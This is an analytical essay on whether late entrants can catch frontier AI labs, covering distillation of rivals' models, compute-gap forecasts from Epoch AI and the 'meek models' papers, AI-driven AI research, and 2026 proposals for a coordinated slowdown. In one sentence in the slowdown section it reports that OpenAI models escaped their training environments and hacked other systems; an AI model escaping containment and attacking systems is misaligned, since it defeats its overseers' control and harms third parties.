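A student that learns only to reproduce its teacher's text will at best equal the teacher. None of R1's students matched R1 on any test in the table, and Hinton's small network came close to the large one without passing it. A developer can raise this limit a little by discarding the teacher's wrong answers or combining several teachers. To do much better than its teacher, the student has to learn from something else, as Meta's Muse Spark must have done to surpass its reported teachers.

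Long tasks make a student's own practice particularly important. The teacher's text mostly shows how to continue from the teacher's own steps, while the student has to recover from its own mistakes. Small differences in reliability also compound. A model that gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time completes 200 steps without an error 37 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent it does so only 13 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning lets the student practise on its own attempts, and DeepSeek expected that adding it would have improved R1's students considerably. But distillation doesn't remove the cost of building practice environments and running the attempts.

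A developer that distills a rival's model also has to wait for the rival to release it. MiniMax may have needed only a day to start collecting a new model's answers, but like any follower it would then have needed weeks or months to train on them and prepare a release. The researchers in Shanghai warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

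Leaders can make distillation harder by restricting access. OpenAI has hidden its reasoning models' full chain of thought since o1, and Anthropic says it is improving its detection of suspicious traffic, checking some customers more carefully and working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House official Michael Kratsios argues that distilled abilities may not hold up over time as such defences improve. The September advisory suggests that companies secretly give slightly altered answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

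A lab can also keep its best model from the public. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and selected organisations got it on April 7, but the public had no comparable model until Fable 5 came out on June 9. Alibaba's alleged campaign ended on June 5, so unless it reached the restricted model, it was collecting answers from weaker versions of Claude. Withholding Mythos Preview delayed distillers by at least two months, but it also kept Anthropic from selling the model widely. Once Fable 5 was on general sale, competitors could start collecting its answers.

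## What the next contenders face: forecasts and arguments

Distillation and copied methods reduce the compute a follower needs. In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that such savings probably couldn't make up for having only a tenth of the leaders' compute. A group at MIT had argued in 2025 that large differences in compute would eventually matter very little. Both conclusions may be right, because the two groups measure the gap differently.

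### A tenfold gap in compute

Epoch's argument rests on one condition. A gain in efficiency narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap is still tenfold. In general,

remaining gap = compute gap × leader's gain / follower's gain

Some purely illustrative numbers show how far this goes. Suppose that distillation makes the follower three times as efficient, that copied methods add another factor of 1.5, and that the leader gains nothing from either. The remaining gap is

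10 / (3 × 1.5) ≈ 2.2

The figure of 2.2 is somewhat too favorable to the follower, because the two savings probably overlap and the leader can learn something from the follower's papers.

OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute each year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a leader's compute grows tenfold in 20 months and 2.2-fold in 7 months, so the savings would cut the follower's delay from 20 months to 7.

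Distillation and copying can only help a company catch up. To overtake the leaders, it would have to find better methods faster than they do. Epoch says a company with little compute might manage this because it can try risky ideas, whereas a failed idea in a very large training run costs a fortune. But testing ideas takes compute too, and some inventions, including the Transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger runs. Epoch therefore suspects that the companies with the most chips have the advantage in finding new methods.

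This argument doesn't fit late entrants with wealthy parent companies well, because most of them don't face a tenfold gap in compute. If half of Meta's 2.3 million H100 equivalents were available for frontier models at the end of 2025, OpenAI had only about 1.5 times as many. The illustrative savings would more than make up for that gap, yet Meta was still well behind the following spring. Compute explains why a company like MiniMax struggles to lead, but not why some companies with plenty of chips have struggled too.

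### Building time against copying time

A newcomer that did invent something better would need a data centre to use it on a large scale. One with a gigawatt of power costs about $45 billion, including the chips, and takes one to two years to build. After o1 showed that reasoning training worked, Google, xAI and Anthropic all released reasoning models within six months. At that speed, larger rivals, which already have the chips, would copy the newcomer's idea well before its data centre opened.

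A company can shorten the wait by building quickly. xAI built its first data centre in four months, although the first 100,000 chips needed only about 0.15 gigawatts. A company can also rent chips, as Reflection AI does from SpaceX, but the owner may want them back.

Amazon and Microsoft already have the data centers and could take capacity back from their customers, but those customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, which can pay a great deal for it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the analyst Dylan Patel argues that the two specialists earn more from each chip than anyone else and can therefore outbid everyone. The forecast in the title is slightly bolder than Epoch's naive illustration of how fast their joint share could grow. The rents that Anthropic pays SpaceX fit his argument well. If he is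 right, a cloud company that wants its own frontier model has to give up more income every year to build one.

### The case that compute will matter less

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They compare a leader whose training budget grows every year with a "meek" developer whose budget stays at $1,000. Both follow the same scaling law for error (L) against training compute (C):

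L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The model has three growth rates:

- Chips perform 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year.
- Better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much each year.
- The leader's budget grows 3.57-fold each year.

The meek developer benefits from the first two, so its effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 3.9-fold a year on a constant budget. The leader's grows 14-fold. After t years, the difference between their errors is

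gap = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start, about 10^20 operations. Putting in the numbers gives the following results.

| Years since the budgets were equal | Leader's budget | Meek developer's budget | Gap in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
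| 20 | $114 trillion | $1,000 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader keeps increasing its spending, because both developers' errors are approaching the same floor of 1.7 and the leader has less and less room to improve. For scale, Gundlach and colleagues cite figures showing that GPT-3's error was 0.8 lower than a large version of GPT-2's.

The leader's spending can't keep growing as assumed for long, since the $114 trillion in the last row is roughly the world's annual output. A leader whose spending levels off is easier to catch, so this doesn't weaken the argument. The result is more sensitive to the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

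The evidence for the model is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models at a fixed low price had been catching up with the best models on a benchmark of exam questions. That comparison measures what a customer can buy for a given price, and a cheap model may be a distilled version of an expensive one. When they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

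They also acknowledge that the scaling law describes the imitation of human text, and they are unsure whether their conclusion holds for reinforcement learning and training on model-written text, which can teach skills beyond imitation. This omission is large because much recent progress came from training after the base model. Their model also assumes that every algorithmic advance is available to all developers. The leaders now keep most of theirs secret, which slows the meek developer's growth.

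### Gaps that close and gaps that don't

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, explain much of the disagreement with Epoch in a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They show that the answer depends on how one measures capability. They call a measure meek if the gap between two developers eventually vanishes even when one's compute grows exponentially faster than the other's. Any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100, is meek. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly. They call all other measures mighty.

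The same two models can therefore converge in their success rates on short tasks while diverging in the length of task they can complete. Suppose that a leader's model makes an error on 0.5 per cent of steps and a follower's on 1 per cent. They complete a ten-step task about 95 and 90 per cent of the time, and the longest task each completes half the time is about 138 steps for the leader and 69 for the follower. If both error rates fall tenfold, success on the ten-step task rises to about 99.5 and 99 per cent, a difference hardly anyone would notice. But the longest task each completes half the time rises to about 1,390 steps for the leader and 690 for the follower, so the gap in length grows tenfold.

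Whether customers keep paying for the best model depends on how much work they want to hand over at once. A programmer who checks a model's work every hour will soon stop caring which model is better, but one who wants to hand over a month's project will keep paying for the leader. Fogelson and colleagues compare the first case to chess, where a cheap phone now beats any human, so a stronger engine doesn't change the result.

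The two indexes used to compare developers also differ in whether they have an upper limit. The Artificial Analysis index has one, so scores bunch together as models approach full marks, and the gaps reopen when the firm introduces harder tests. This may partly explain why Meta's gap with the leader widened so much in October. Scales like the ECI have no limit and rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. On these scales, a company that always has a tenth of the leader's compute stays the same number of points behind, while one with a fixed budget falls further behind every year.

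The meek-models result is not very encouraging for a late entrant that wants to lead. It predicts that many developers will eventually do today's work well, perhaps after a long period in which the gap widens. Fogelson and colleagues also point out that some rewards go to whoever is ahead, even if the lead is small. Such rewards, for example a contract for the best model on a test, would still go to the company with the most compute.

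### AI systems that do AI research

All of these arguments assume that people do the research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI systems would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said that matching experts in every field was at least most of a decade away.

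He gives three pieces of evidence about the present. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of coding-agent users among the researchers went from using about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 in one summer. The METR finding is the strongest because it comes from outsiders and concerns results. OpenAI's figure shows only how much its researchers used the agents.

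Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where an AI system had just solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. AI is best at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and he thinks AI research consists largely of such problems, since a new training method either improves the model or doesn't. The analogy is weaker than he suggests because checking whether a training method works at full scale may take thousands of chips for weeks, while checking a proof takes little computing power.

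Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar objection in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel published two weeks later. He doubts that better AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips could keep speeding up their own progress for long. He puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts it at over 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

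These forecasts have very different implications for late entrants. If Erdil is right that research will remain tied to chips, a company that buys enough of them still has a chance. If Patel is right, the company with the best AI researchers pulls away. If the frontier's pace doubled from 14 ECI points a year to 28, a follower that stayed six months behind would trail by 14 points instead of 7. If its own research sped up less than the frontier's, it would also fall more than six months behind.

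Followers can get some of the same help, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models, but the terms of use may force them to rely on their own weaker models or on open-weight ones. A lab can also keep its best model for its own researchers, as Anthropic did for a time with Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Epoch AI judged that the gains from this help were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. METR's findings suggest that the change had begun by autumn.

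A lab that withholds a model loses revenue that would pay for its next data centre, so a lab with other sources of money can afford to withhold its models for longer.

### Money and chips

Anthropic now has such a source. On November 19, 2026 it raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, in what the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering ever. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price, so it had sold only about 5 per cent of itself. The sum is far less than Amazon's planned capital spending for the year, but it would pay for 1.8 gigawatts of data centres at $45 billion per gigawatt, and it is ten times what Safe Superintelligence has raised in total.

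The specialist labs' revenue had also been growing quickly. Epoch AI noted in May that Anthropic's was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year. It also cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have five or six gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026, and an internal OpenAI forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Google and Meta were far richer than the companies they were chasing when they began their efforts, but a company that starts now can't count on outspending the specialist labs.

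The specialists' growth may also slow because they have been increasing their compute faster than manufacturers increase the world's supply, which they can do only until they use most of it. Epoch calculates that quadrupling their compute every year after that would require worldwide spending on AI to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the specialists would slow down in a few years, and a follower would have an easier target, as Google did in 2023.

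For Chinese contenders, the supply of chips also depends on US policy. Epoch AI thought in April that export controls and China's weak chip industry made it unlikely that the gap with American labs would narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, who heads the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, had said it might be widening. One way around the controls was to rent Nvidia chips in other countries, but a US rule that took effect on November 19 makes this harder. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such chips abroad.

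If Fogelson and colleagues are right, controls of this kind would only delay a rival on abilities with an upper limit, provided its chips and algorithms keep improving at all. On abilities without a limit, they could keep it behind for as long as they last. The controls don't directly restrict American late entrants but may still affect them, because Chinese labs publish many of the best open-weight models that late entrants can learn from. If the Chinese labs fall further behind, those models will too.

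### What it means for an agreement to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They argued that competitive pressure makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Shengjia Zhao of Meta's new lab contributed one of the supporting comments.

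Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in September. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes his three steps:

1. Frontier labs give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with offices and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to follow.
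2. Labs in democratic countries agree, with government help, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, starting with bans on obviously dangerous uses. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop better versions of themselves.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday. Elon Musk was among the supporters.

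Mark Zuckerberg refused three days later. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes his view that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required" for safety, and can act on its own. He pointed to legal liability and to Meta's decision to delay its Muse assistant for several months. He also wrote that companies should use most of their compute to serve people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds Zuckerberg's main economic argument, that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly said companies should pause if a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Huang has an obvious interest in that advice because Nvidia sells the chips.

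Zuckerberg's argument works best when the harm falls on the customer, because an assistant that spends its owner's money foolishly will lose users. Market pressure is much weaker when the harm falls on someone else or happens before there is a product. That summer, OpenAI models had escaped from their training environments and hacked other systems, and customers couldn't have prevented it by choosing a different assistant. Liability covers some of these cases, but a company can't pay for damage greater than its value. A company can also delay an assistant without slowing down its research, and Meta released its much stronger Wonder models about a month after the assistant.

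Amodei's side has a difficulty of its own, which is that Meta was catching up. Forlini reported in October that Zuckerberg had repeated his refusal just as Meta reached the frontier on some tests, and described Meta as the possible "weakest link" of any agreement. A rough calculation shows how much one outsider could matter. Suppose that the signatories cut their pace from 14 ECI points a year to 7, while a company 7 points behind continues at 14. It draws level after

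7 / (14 − 7) = 1 year

From then on, the signatories must either let the outsider lead or speed up again. The outsider might take longer to catch up if it depends on copying and distillation, because it has less to copy when the leaders slow down. If its own pace fell to 10 points a year, it would need two years and four months. A slowdown therefore gives the leaders more time if followers depend on their work than if followers can make progress by themselves.

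Meta's new lab took little more than a year to come close to the leaders on the tests used at the time. If other rich companies can do the same, an agreement among four labs would cover too few of the companies that matter, and negotiators would have to include firms that haven't yet started. If Epoch is right about compute, the negotiators' task is easier, because only companies with gigawatts of chips could break the agreement, and these companies are few and their data centres are hard to hide.

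The meek-models result makes a lasting agreement harder to imagine. If a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, needs only a certain level of skill, many developers would eventually reach that level no matter who leads. Gundlach and colleagues therefore describe a "governance window", a limited period when only a few large organisations have the most capable models and can develop safety procedures before everyone else catches up. They also warn that these organisations could use that time to gather power.

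By November, Amodei was proposing principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote of a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". In such a world, a law has one clear advantage over a pact, because it also applies to companies that refuse to sign and those that enter later. But an American law wouldn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, and ABC News listed President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to any coordinated slowdown.
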